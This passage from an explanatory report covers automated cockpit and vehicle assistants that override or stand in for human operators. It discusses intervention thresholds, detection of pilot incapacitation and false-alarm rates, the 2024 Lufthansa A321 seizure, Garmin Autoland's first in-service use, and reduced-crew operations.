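| 1.4% to 23% | Resist, but yield to force |
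| Above 23% | Block |

Soft protection is useful over such a wide range here because the operators who push through the resistance are mostly the ones who are right. If a panicking pilot pulls as hard as one who has seen a mountain ahead, the resistance stops both or neither, and this advantage disappears. Boeing's approach therefore assumes that pilots who are right are more likely to push through than pilots who are wrong, which engineers would have to test with pilots under stress.

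### Why the inputs are hard to know

The losses depend on circumstances that the machine may be unable to detect. Stopping a pull at 2.5 g does no harm on most flights, but may kill everyone on board if there is a mountain ahead. An average Lb over all flights would hide this difference. It is more useful to calculate separate thresholds for situations the machine can distinguish, and to leave the decision to the operator when it can't tell them apart.

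Auto GCAS is a favourable case for letting the machine override the pilot. By the time it acts, hardly any pilot would choose to continue, and an unnecessary 5 g pull usually does much less harm than a crash. Override is much harder to justify when an assistant blocks a fuel cut because it has identified the other engine as the faulty one. The block may save the only working engine, as it might have on the ATR 72, but if the assistant is wrong, it keeps supplying fuel to a fire. Requiring a second, deliberate action from the pilot would be easier to justify than an absolute refusal.

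False interventions are also hard to measure because a good system produces so few. Sixteen of the flights that Briggs describes tested whether the F/A-18 system would interfere with normal flying over desert and mountains. Even if none of 16 independent flights had a false recovery, the true rate could statistically still be about one flight in six. The Navy's case for readiness therefore depends heavily on how closely the aircraft's behaviour matched the simulator, where engineers can run far more cases. The published totals of Auto GCAS saves don't include a count of unnecessary recoveries.

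LeClair and colleagues call an early recovery a nuisance if the pilot can safely leave it alone, and an unsafe condition if it would lead to a crash unless she intervened. Designers must make unsafe conditions much less likely than nuisances. A single figure for "false interventions" would combine the two. LeClair and colleagues also accept that regulators may have to certify a system with a small chance of causing a collision if it prevents many more.

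### What a false intervention does to trust

At the 9% threshold, the machine would be wrong in ten out of eleven interventions. These interventions might still be justified by the arithmetic, but an operator who experienced them would probably switch the machine off. LeClair and colleagues note that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable ground warnings that sound too readily, and a machine that seizes the controls is more intrusive than a warning.

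The calculation should include the protection lost when false interventions make operators more likely to disable the system. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that this loss is zero. If each false intervention adds 4 units of loss in this way, Lb rises from 1 to 5 and the threshold rises from 9% to 33%. The 4 is invented, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the true value.

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from the Australian air safety investigators' society, describes fierce resistance from pilots to Auto GCAS, despite its potential to save their lives. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the chevrons, and a recovery that resembled the one they would fly themselves. They had extensive experience of the system, so ordinary squadron pilots may need more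 persuading.

Too much trust is also dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expect the system to save them, and might use the chevrons to judge how low they can go. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) writes that carmakers limited automatic emergency braking to reducing collision damage, partly because Japanese authorities feared that drivers would stop paying attention if it prevented collisions altogether.

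Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. They rarely see it work, it acts for only a few seconds, and they would have no time to correct it if it failed, so relying on it would gain them little and could kill them. The argument is plausible for ordinary driving, though people don't always weigh such risks carefully. It is less convincing for a fighter pilot, who can gain an advantage in combat by flying closer to the ground.

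## Detecting that the operator is incapacitated

Auto GCAS acts on the aircraft's predicted path, so it doesn't need to know whether the pilot is conscious. An assistant that takes over because its operator is incapacitated has to assess the operator, whose fitness is much harder to measure than a flight path.

### Total or partial, obvious or subtle

The International Civil Aviation Organization defines incapacitation as any reduction in medical fitness that is likely to jeopardise flight safety. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), written for a European study of reduced-crew operations that EASA managed and NLR led, places incapacitation on two axes. One runs from total to partial, according to how many tasks the pilot can still do, and the other from obvious to subtle, according to how easily someone else would notice.

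| | Obvious | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Total | A seizure | Sleep, in a pilot who sits upright behind sunglasses |
| Partial | Food poisoning, in a pilot who can still use the radio between bouts of vomiting | A mild lack of oxygen, in a pilot who feels well but reacts slowly and judges badly |

Detection also depends on how fast the incapacitation develops. A pilot with growing chest pain may have time to report it and hand over control, but a seizure may give no warning.

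Total and obvious incapacitation can be violent, but a colleague knows what has happened. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) describes a Boeing 737 first officer who had a seizure during an approach. He screamed, pushed the right rudder pedal all the way and slumped over the controls. The aircraft descended to 1,000 feet above the ground before flight attendants pulled him off the controls, and the captain then landed safely.

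Partial and subtle cases are harder because the operator can still give commands. In the same records, the captain of an Airbus A300 had a stroke during an approach. He flew too fast, did not ask for the landing gear, and only nodded when the first officer questioned him. After landing, he applied full takeoff power on the taxiway. The first officer reduced the power, the captain applied it again, and the first officer shut down the engines. An assistant that treated every operator input as a valid override would have accepted the captain's command for takeoff power.

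DeJohn and colleagues found 39 incapacitations, in which a pilot could do no flight duties, and 11 impairments, in which a pilot could still do some. None of the incapacitations led to an accident, but two of the flights with impaired pilots ended in one. On one flight the crew was badly short of sleep, and on the other the captain wore contact lenses that made him think his aircraft was higher than it was. The researchers thought neither crew had realised how serious the problem was.

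### How often it happens

The 39 incapacitations occurred over 85.7 million flight hours on US airlines between 1993 and 1998, a rate of about 0.45 per million hours. Rutten and colleagues use this figure as the upper rate for medical incapacitation in flight. Their conclusion mistakenly gives it per 10 million hours, and Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) repeat the error in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*. Because each aircraft had at least two pilots, the rate per pilot is roughly half as high.

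The count of impairments is much less reliable. Milder problems should be at least as common as severe ones, yet DeJohn and colleagues found only about a quarter as many, which they attribute to underreporting. An impairment may be recorded only if the pilot reports it, while a heart attack leads to an emergency landing and a hospital visit, which are both recorded. Rutten and colleagues conclude that there are no reliable data on partial incapacitation because nobody collects them systematically.

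Estimates of incapacitation rates by age are uncertain, even for sudden and complete incapacitation. For pilots aged 55 to 64, they range from 0.06 to 1.04 cases per million hours. The lower estimate is based on deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the general population and the upper one on hospital admissions, both adjusted for pilots' better health.

The European study also surveyed pilots through airlines and unions in late 2023 and used 6,300 of the responses. On average, the pilots reported these events:

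| Event | About once in |
|---|---|
| Asked a colleague about fitness to fly because of suspected fatigue | 172 flight hours |
| Noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague | 435 flight hours |
| Felt ill and almost unfit to fly | 625 flight hours |
| Took control because of a colleague's subtle incapacitation | 1,667 flight hours |
| Took control because of a colleague's total incapacitation | 10,000 flight hours |

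The last figure equals 100 per million hours, about 220 times the rate in the US records. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions. Many respondents counted fatigue, the problem they mentioned most. A sleeping colleague may count as totally incapacitated in a survey but never appear in a medical database. The questionnaire also did not define subtle incapacitation.

Imperfect memory and the averaging method may widen the gap. Some pilots answered "999" to questions about how often they had asked about a colleague's fitness, apparently to mean "very often". The survey averaged each pilot's own rate, so an event reported by a pilot with 300 hours counts far more than one reported by a pilot with 15,000. Pilots who worry about reduced crews may also have been more likely to respond. However, the survey misses every subtle case that the colleague failed to notice. The true rate of safety-relevant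 incapacitation probably lies between the two sources' estimates, but that range is very wide.

### Asking for a response

Airline pilots learn a "two communications" rule for detecting subtle incapacitation. A pilot should suspect it if a colleague does not respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one if the aircraft is also departing significantly from its normal flight profile or procedure.

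In a 1971 simulator study by Harper and colleagues, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 1.5 minutes on average, to detect a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation. A quarter of the sessions ended in a simulated crash. A later series by Chapman had better results, but its pilots knew that an incapacitation was coming. Observers judged that 8 of the 500 exercises in which an aircraft system also failed would have ended in an accident, compared with 2 of the 800 without such a failure. A system failure therefore seems to make a colleague's incapacitation more dangerous, though the numbers are small.

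An assistant could apply the same rule, since it can ask questions aloud and compare the flight with the flight plan. Like a human colleague, it would have trouble with a pilot who answers normally but reasons badly. A human can at least argue with such a pilot, although Rutten and colleagues note that the pilot may deny anything is wrong.

Trains use a cruder test. The driver has to keep operating a pedal or button, often called a dead man's switch, and if she stops, the train sounds a warning and then brakes. The switch can fail if the driver's body keeps it pressed, as happened at Waterfall in Australia in 2003. The driver had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve and seven people died. Newer designs require repeated presses, but drivers can learn to make them almost without thinking, and the repetition can injure muscles and joints.

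Ships use a slower alertness check because a ship in open water usually takes longer to get into danger. Under the International Maritime Organization's 2002 standard for bridge watch alarms, the officer on watch must respond at a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If she doesn't, a light comes on, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds an alarm calls the master or a backup officer. With the longest interval, if an officer collapsed just after responding, it could take twelve and a half minutes for the system to alert anyone else.

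A response button mainly detects an operator who can't move or is deeply asleep. It is a poor test of whether the operator can still make a sound decision. A question that requires thought, such as what the next waypoint is or how much fuel remains, would test this better but interrupt the operator more.

### Control activity, eyes and vital signs

Other methods monitor the operator passively. Boeing's crew alertness monitor measures the time since a pilot last used certain panels, switches or the microphone. If that time gets too long, the system displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE". It suppresses the message below 20,000 feet, during a climb and with the flaps out.

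In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a similar device, based on the idea that a drowsy pilot uses the aircraft's systems less. Cabon and colleagues tested it with 28 pilots on 28 flights and found that control activity alone was not a reliable enough sign of fatigue. They suggested adding a measure such as eye movement. Inactivity is hard to interpret because a fit pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything for a long time, and better automation leaves her with less to do.

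Counting inputs also fails when an incapacitated pilot keeps making them, as the A300 captain did. A better system would compare each input with what the situation requires. It would also have to distinguish a confused pilot from one who has a good reason to do something unusual. Researchers have proposed such systems, but Rutten and colleagues found none in practical use.

Sensors can measure the pilot's body directly, but each has weaknesses:

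| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and eyelids | Sleep, drowsiness, staring | Sunglasses, drooping eyelids, changing light or a turned head can spoil it |
| Heart rate | A stopped heart; possibly stress or fatigue | Movement and talking disturb chest sensors, and a wrist sensor must fit just right |
| Electrical activity of the brain | Sleep, loss of concentration | Electromagnetic fields interfere, and full sets of electrodes take a long time to fit |
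| Blood oxygen in the brain, by infrared light | Changes in brain activity | It responds slowly and needs lengthy calibration |
| Skin conductance | Changes in emotional arousal | It needs a reference recording and does not reveal what caused the change |

Open eyes don't prove that a pilot understands what she sees, and a pilot with impaired judgement may have a perfectly ordinary pulse.

Hospitals monitor many of these signals, but under easier conditions. One method processes brain signals from the forehead to track the depth of anaesthesia. Rutten and colleagues think developers might adapt it to detect unconsciousness, but only after considerable time and testing. Even in hospitals, electrical interference affects it.

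Every detection method has a threshold, and setting it to reduce false alarms means missing more cases. Rutten and colleagues warn that a detector strict enough to avoid most false alarms may not react until a pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes. They recommend combining methods because none detects every kind of incapacitation.

How a designer combines detectors affects both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of cases and their misses are independent. If either can raise the alarm, together they catch 99.75%, but their false alarms add up. If the alarm requires both, false alarms become rare, but the pair catches only about 90% of cases. Real detectors are also unlikely to be independent. A pilot who bends down to find a chart may hide her face from the camera and stop touching the controls at the same moment, so both detectors may give a false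 alarm together.

### Ten minutes alone in an A321

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board when the co-pilot had a seizure while alone on the flight deck. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2025), from Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, gives the timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | The captain leaves for the lavatory |
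| 10:32:06 | The co-pilot's seizure begins |
| 10:32:15 | He accidentally switches off one of the flight-control computers |
| 10:32:19 | He pushes hard on the right rudder pedal, which sets off a warning |
| 10:34:51 | A controller begins the first of three calls, none of which he answers |
| 10:39:27 | The captain makes the first of five attempts to get in with the normal procedure |
| 10:41:52 | The captain uses the emergency code |
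| 10:42:04 | The co-pilot opens the door from inside |

The captain had spoken with the co-pilot just before leaving and noticed nothing unusual. When he returned, the co-pilot was pale, sweating and moving strangely. A doctor among the passengers treated the co-pilot, and the captain diverted to Madrid and landed about 20 minutes later.

The autopilot stayed on throughout. It corrected a 5-degree roll caused by the push on the pedal and followed the planned route, including a turn. But it may have been close to disengaging, because that takes a push of between 450 and 500 newtons on the pedal, and the co-pilot's push reached 488. CIAIAC also found three other European events since 2019 in which a suddenly incapacitated pilot moved the controls by accident. The autopilot disconnected in two of them, but a second pilot was there to take over.

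Several kinds of detector might have missed this seizure. In the first 46 seconds, the co-pilot also changed the weather radar's mode and turned on the sound of a radio beacon. An inactivity timer that registered these inputs would have restarted each time, as if he were working normally. A detector that checked for a pulse would have found one. A ship's alarm with a 12-minute interval might not have sounded before the captain returned.

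Ten minutes after the seizure began, the co-pilot was able to reach the door and open it, although he was not fit to fly. He later remembered flying over Zaragoza and then receiving help from the crew and the doctor, but nothing in between. In that state he could perhaps also have pressed an "I'm OK" button, which gives designers even more reason not to treat such a press as proof that the operator is fit.

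An assistant that looked at the whole pattern would have had better evidence. A fit pilot has no reason to push a rudder pedal that hard in cruise. Thirteen seconds after the seizure began, the assistant could have asked him to respond and, if he did not, called the captain back from the lavatory. The unanswered radio calls two and a half minutes later would have confirmed the problem.

Another remedy needed no software. Lufthansa had once required a second authorised person, such as a flight attendant, to be on the flight deck whenever a pilot left, but dropped the rule after deciding that it did not make flights safer. CIAIAC thought that a second person could have noticed the seizure, raised the alarm and opened the door. It recommended that EASA tell airlines about the event so that they could reassess the risk.

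Better medical checks would probably not have helped. The co-pilot had passed an examination nine months earlier, and Spain's aviation medical service said that no examination could have detected his condition unless he had already had symptoms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector never misses an incapacitation and raises one false alarm every 10,000 hours. An airline pilot who flies 700 hours a year would see a false alarm about once every 14 years.

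But incapacitation is far rarer still. In a million hours, the detector would raise 100 false alarms and, at the rate in the US records, 0.45 true ones:

100 / 0.45 ≈ 222 false alarms for each true one

The chance that any given alarm is real is then 0.45 / 100.45, or about 0.45%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 2.2 million hours. A single pilot's rate of incapacitation is perhaps half as high, so with one pilot the limit would be one false alarm in about 4.4 million hours.

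If the assistant took control at every alarm, it would almost always be displacing a fit pilot. Under the previous section's threshold for blocking a command, an immediate takeover at these odds makes sense only if leaving an incapacitated pilot in charge does more than about 220 times as much harm as displacing a fit one. That may be true close to the ground, but in cruise with the autopilot on, waiting another half minute usually does very little harm.

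The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on how often pilots are incapacitated. At the survey's rate for total incapacitation, the same detector would raise one false alarm for each true one. If it also detected severe fatigue, as Rutten and colleagues want, a larger share of its alarms would be true. But no detector comes close to catching every tired pilot, and taking over the aircraft is rarely the right response to tiredness.

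The uncertainty also makes it hard to set a safety target, because the same target could require a good detector or none, depending on which incapacitation rate is used. Rutten and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as a "major" failure, which regulators allow no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If this limit applies to incapacitations that happen and go undetected, an aircraft with no detector would already meet it at the US rate, but at the survey's rate for total incapacitation, a detector could miss no more than one case in ten.

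### Ask, alert, then act

In a graded response, the assistant reacts to the first, weak alarm only by asking the operator a question. If the operator doesn't answer, the assistant alerts someone else, such as the resting pilot or the cabin crew. It takes wider action only if nobody responds or the aircraft is in danger. Systems on trains and ships already work roughly this way, giving a warning before they brake the train or call the ship's master.

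The question is an easy way to remove most of the false alarms. The table below is based on the same detector, the US rate, and the assumption that an incapacitated pilot never answers.

| Share of fit pilots who answer in time | Needless alerts per million hours | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| No question asked | 100 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 4% |
| 99% | 1 | 31% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 82% |

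Designers would have to measure that share among pilots who have just set off a false alarm. A pilot with a faulty headset, for example, may trigger the detector by not answering the radio and then miss the question for the same reason.

It is also generous to assume that an incapacitated pilot won't respond to the alarm. A pilot who answers out of habit would cancel a correct alarm, so the assistant should not treat a single answer as proof of fitness. If the pilot presses the button but the aircraft keeps departing from its clearance, the assistant should ask again in a way that requires thought, or call a colleague anyway. Calling a colleague is a useful middle step because the colleague can look at the pilot, and a false alarm would mainly just interrupt the colleague's rest.

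Grading takes time, and there is enough of it in cruise but not at takeoff or just before landing. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say that detection in those phases must be almost instantaneous, or the aircraft must have some protection against leaving its safe limits. An aircraft with one pilot for the whole flight therefore needs a much better detector than one with a single pilot only in cruise.

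### Privacy and pilots' acceptance

A system that monitors a pilot's heart, eyes or brain collects medical information about an employee. Rutten and colleagues say that European data protection law and national confidentiality laws prohibit using such data outside medical treatment or approved research. They add that the law or pilots' refusal may prevent such monitoring altogether. The General Data Protection Regulation is somewhat less strict, because it also permits the use of such data with explicit consent, for occupational medicine, or under laws that serve a substantial public interest. But an employee may not feel free to refuse consent, so regulators would probably need a specific legal basis.

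Pilots have practical reasons to worry about being monitored. The 39 incapacitations in the US study led to 16 denials of a medical certificate, which a pilot needs to fly. Rutten and colleagues cite research suggesting that aeromedical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. Pilots would have a similar reason to avoid or defeat the monitor if an airline or a medical examiner could search its recordings for early signs of illness.

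A designer can reduce the conflict by collecting and keeping less data. The assistant could analyse the signals on board, delete them after the flight and keep only a record of alarms. Control activity and answers to spoken questions reveal less about a pilot's health than a heart trace does, which is a reason to try them first. Body sensors may also be uncomfortable, since pilots would have to wear them for hours, and some pilots may find a camera pointed at their faces just as intrusive.

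### The dispute over one pilot in cruise

Detecting incapacitation became a central issue because of a proposal for extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly during the cruise phase of a long flight while the other rested. A European study that ended in June 2025 compared this with today's two-pilot flights. EASA reports that the study, using current cockpits as the reference, found that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". EASA lists five main areas of concern: monitoring for incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as using the lavatory.

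This means that equal safety has not been shown. The researchers could not have measured a higher accident rate, because no airline flies large passenger aircraft this way.

Manufacturers argue that new equipment can compensate for the missing pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise a 2022 presentation in which Airbus's aims include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping the pilot deal with system failures and allowing a safe lavatory break. Certain aircraft can already descend automatically after losing cabin pressure or follow a TCAS instruction without the pilot. The industry also sees possible efficiency gains, since the pilots could take longer rests in turn. But the manufacturers have not explained in detail how they would meet the aims, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would succeed.

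The Lufthansa flight provides evidence for both sides. The autopilot kept 205 people safe for ten minutes while the only pilot at the controls was incapacitated, and the rules already allow one pilot to be alone briefly without monitoring. The manufacturers could fairly argue that a good detector would have made that flight safer. But the captain was awake and a few steps away, whereas a resting pilot might be asleep.

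Pilots' unions want two pilots on the flight deck at all times. The European Cockpit Association objects that reduced crew operations are meant to stretch flight time limits by giving pilots longer rests on board. The US-based Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) represents more than 80,000 pilots, and its president called flying with one pilot "insane". In *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025), ALPA argues that no current technology can reliably detect incapacitation.

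The "new study" in that title is a three-page commentary, *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025). Ries Simons also worked on the European incapacitation report, so the commentary's agreement with that report is not independent confirmation. Its point about medical standards is still serious. Under the usual rule, regulators accept a pilot whose chance of incapacitation is up to 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. They assume that a second pilot cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000, to about one in a billion per hour. Without a second pilot at the controls, regulators can't use that factor and would need a new way to decide who is fit to fly.

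Accident records also support the unions' position, though less strongly than they first appear to. In US data from 1980 to 1989, 32 incapacitations in on-demand commercial flying, such as charters, were associated with 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases. However, the charter aircraft of the 1980s had much less automation than a modern airliner, so the comparison shows the value of a second pilot only when no capable assistant is available.

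EASA plans to develop a "smart cockpit", including monitoring of the crew's alertness and fitness, and to use it first on flights with two pilots. Any later move to fewer pilots would depend on data from those flights. This order is sensible because the second pilot can dismiss a false alarm before it does much harm, while correct alarms are useful from the start.

Such flights would measure false alarms much faster than missed cases. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 hours, an airline would need about 30,000 hours without one. But at the US rate, even 10 million hours would include only four or five medical incapacitations, too few to tell a detector that catches 99% from one that catches 80%. Developers would have to supplement the flights with data from simulated incapacitations, hospital patients and sleep-deprived volunteers, none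 of which is quite the same as data from a pilot falling ill in the seat.

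## Acting for an incapacitated operator and handing control back

An assistant that gets no answer to a question can usually wait. If the operator is unconscious, though, waiting may be the most dangerous option, so the assistant has to act without approval. It continues until it reaches a minimal-risk state, which is the safest condition it can reach unaided, such as a landing or a controlled stop.

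The operator must still be able to override the assistant at all times, because most alarms may be false and an ill operator may recover. The cancel button must therefore work for a fit pilot and, ideally, reject input from a confused one.

### Garmin's emergency landing system

The avionics company Garmin makes Autoland, which lands small aircraft and business jets when the pilot can't. The Air Current traces the idea to a 1999 Learjet crash in South Dakota. The cabin had lost pressure, the pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours, and all six people on board died. Garmin began flight tests in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016 and obtained certification in 2020.

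A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time. If the cabin loses pressure, another Garmin function first begins an emergency descent, and Autoland starts automatically if the descent goes on for long enough.

Autoland first engages the autopilot and automatic throttle. It keeps the wings level and the speed steady, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it chooses an airport. It compares airports by fixed features, such as runway size, and by data link reports of changing conditions, such as wind and rain. It then flies there and broadcasts its intentions on the emergency frequency and the airport's frequency. Near the airport it lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown it keeps to the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

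A pilot can cancel the automatic landing by disconnecting the autopilot. Garmin expected that only frightened passengers might be awake, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to air traffic control, which keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. This helps prevent passengers from interrupting the landing, but a confused pilot could still cancel it by reaching for the familiar disconnect button.

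### The King Air over Colorado

Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop. Two pilots were flying it from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reports that the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent function and Autoland engaged.

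The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. An automated voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right. The tower controller treated the King Air as having no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway in case someone could hear, and told other pilots that the airport was closed. The King Air landed safely at about 2.20 p.m.

Neither pilot was incapacitated. Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, says they chose to leave Autoland on because of cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. It says they were monitoring the system and were ready to take over. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the event, so this account comes from a company with an interest in defending them.

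The decision is easy to defend on those facts. The pilots did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and if their oxygen had failed too, the system would already have been flying them to a runway. But the automatic announcement was wrong. Autoland had engaged because of the low cabin pressure, which is weak evidence that two people wearing oxygen masks are incapacitated. A message that gave the cause and listed the crew's condition as unknown would have been more accurate and just as useful to the controller.

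### What the design had not provided for

A conscious pilot may want to let the system fly while she talks to the controller. A nearby listener recorded one of the King Air's pilots explaining that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio said that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The crew therefore had much the same all-or-nothing choice as the pilots in the Cranfield checklist study.

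Autoland also can't perform a go-around. If a vehicle strayed onto the runway, a fit pilot would have to notice it, cancel the system close to the ground and climb by hand. The supplement to the King Air's flight manual describes the system only in outline and doesn't mention this limit. The Air Current could not establish whether any operators had developed formal training or procedures for pilots who monitor Autoland.

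These gaps exist because Garmin and the FAA assumed during certification that the crew could do nothing. Phil Straub, who leads Garmin's aviation business, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its pilot is unlikely to end well, so even an imperfect landing system is a large improvement. Regulators therefore let Garmin meet lower reliability standards than those for the systems that land airliners in fog. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has specified which requirements were relaxed.

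The risk of relying on an automatic landing system depends heavily on who uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that one automatic landing in 1,000 ends in a crash. On the US airline figures, a lone pilot becomes incapacitated about 0.2 times per million flight hours, so an incapacitation would lead to a crash about once in 5 billion hours. This is well within the usual airliner target of no more than one catastrophe per billion hours.

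Now suppose a false alarm starts the system once in 10,000 hours and fit pilots always leave it on. The resulting landings would cause a crash about once in 10 million hours. On these numbers, the safety case depends on fit pilots cancelling the system. The King Air crew had a real emergency, so the risks of leaving the system on and flying by hand were closer, because ice, mountains and the loss of cabin pressure also made flying by hand more dangerous.

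The rules on when a conscious pilot may use Autoland are not entirely clear either. The flight manual supplement limits it to emergencies caused by incapacitation, although the FAA says a partially incapacitated pilot may use it. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies as well. The operating company relied on a pilot's general authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

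FlightGlobal reported that the FAA was investigating, but the agency does not appear to have published any findings. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded real-world activation by mid-October. That landing went well, but even a system that failed half the time could easily succeed once, so the case for Autoland's reliability depends on Garmin's tests. Autoland has not yet landed an aircraft in service for a pilot who was actually incapacitated.

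### Stopping a car whose driver does not respond

Incapacitation is simpler to handle in a car, because the car can stop. Rutten and colleagues describe systems in some expensive cars that take control and stop the car safely if the driver has not used the accelerator, brake or steering wheel for a set time.

Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the car may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two different signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. Otherwise it warns her at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask her to take over, and it must make this request more insistent within 4 seconds. If she still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows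 to a stop, generally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres during those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. If the driver lost consciousness just after showing the required signs, a little over a minute could pass before the car stopped, even with the shortest normal wait after the request.

The first version of the regulation had the car stop in its own lane. Stopping there may be the car's best option, but on a motorway the traffic behind could hit it. Later amendments let suitably equipped cars change lanes to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. Changing lanes is also risky, so the better choice depends on the traffic and on how well the car can detect it.

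Where the driver must watch the road, UN Regulation 171 requires the assistance system to escalate its warnings and then stop the car if the driver remains unresponsive. UN Regulation 79, on steering, covers a related emergency function that can steer the car to a stopping place if the driver becomes unresponsive.

In all these cases, the driver can take over while the car is slowing, so a false alarm causes a fit driver little trouble if she reacts quickly. Aviation differs mainly in time scale. The King Air's system announced its landing 19 minutes ahead, and a pilot's condition, the weather and the state of the runway can all change in that time.

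### Keeping an airliner flying until the other pilot arrives

In extended minimum-crew operations, the assistant would have to wake the resting pilot and keep the aircraft safe until she could take over, but it would not normally have to land. Rutten and colleagues estimate that the flight deck might be without a working pilot for several minutes, and the returning pilot would then need more time to wake up fully and understand the situation.

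The autopilot therefore has to keep working through failures that would make many current autopilots disconnect. The aircraft must also deal with emergencies that can't wait:

| Emergency | What the aircraft must do alone | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cabin pressure | Descend to a safe altitude | Systems from Airbus, Dassault and Garmin |
| Another aircraft on a collision course | Fly the TCAS manoeuvre | An Airbus autopilot mode |
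| Sinking towards high mountains after an engine failure | Avoid the ground, unless the route avoids the mountains | Auto GCAS on fighters, and tests on larger aircraft |
| Engine fire | Shut down the correct engine and release the extinguishing agent | Rutten and colleagues name no system that does this |

The engine fire is the hardest case because nobody is available to confirm which engine to shut down. The assistant would have to wait for the pilot unless a fallible detector indicated that she was incapacitated. A cautious design would require more than the detector's alarm before letting the assistant act alone. For example, it could also require that the pilot had not answered the fire warning and that a second sensor had confirmed the fire.

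Rapid loss of cabin pressure is a separate danger for a sleeping pilot. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds after it happens. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, doubt that a sleeping pilot could wake up, recognise the danger and put on a mask within 15 seconds. If the pilot can't, both pilots depend on the automatic descent to survive.

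With one pilot for the whole flight, there is no resting colleague on board to take over, so the assistant would have to be able to complete or abandon a takeoff, choose an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude in their report on single-pilot operations that such an aircraft must in practice be capable of flying itself. The pilot would then add value by making decisions about events that nobody had foreseen. This weakens the economic case for single-pilot operations, because the airline would have to pay for both nearly full autonomy and a pilot.

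### Help from the ground

A person on the ground could do some of the second pilot's work. In one version, a ground operator works with a single flight from takeoff to landing. Rutten and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it saves no staff and makes communication harder.

In the other version, a ground operator supervises several flights and gives one full attention when it needs help. Medical emergencies are rare enough that two at once would be very unlikely. But a closed airport or a line of thunderstorms could affect several flights together, and a ground operator busy with one sick pilot can't help the other crews. An airline would have to staff for these shared problems as well as for the average day.

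Ground operators would also face the same monitoring difficulties as pilots. They could get bored during long quiet periods, then have to take on an unfamiliar flight and a heavy workload within seconds in a crisis. Rutten and colleagues report that researchers don't yet understand these effects well enough. For shift changes, Rutten and colleagues expect something like current practice in air traffic control, where the incoming operator watches for the last 5 to 10 minutes of the previous shift. An emergency may leave less time to prepare.

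The data link is the other weak point. If a ground operator can command the aircraft, an attacker might be able to as well, and the link could fail while the pilot is incapacitated. A ground operator can help choose a better airport or warn the emergency services, but the aircraft still needs its own way to reach a minimal-risk state.

CORDIS's *REduced or Single Pilot Operation iNcapacitation Safety Enhancement* describes RESPONSE, a European project led by Collins Aerospace that proposes two assistants. One would help the pilot with workload and priorities, and the other would filter information for the air traffic controller. By August 2025 the partners were building prototypes for a return to land after an aircraft failure. The project aims only to work out a concept, so it can't yet show whether the arrangement would work if the pilot were unconscious.

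### How long it takes to wake up

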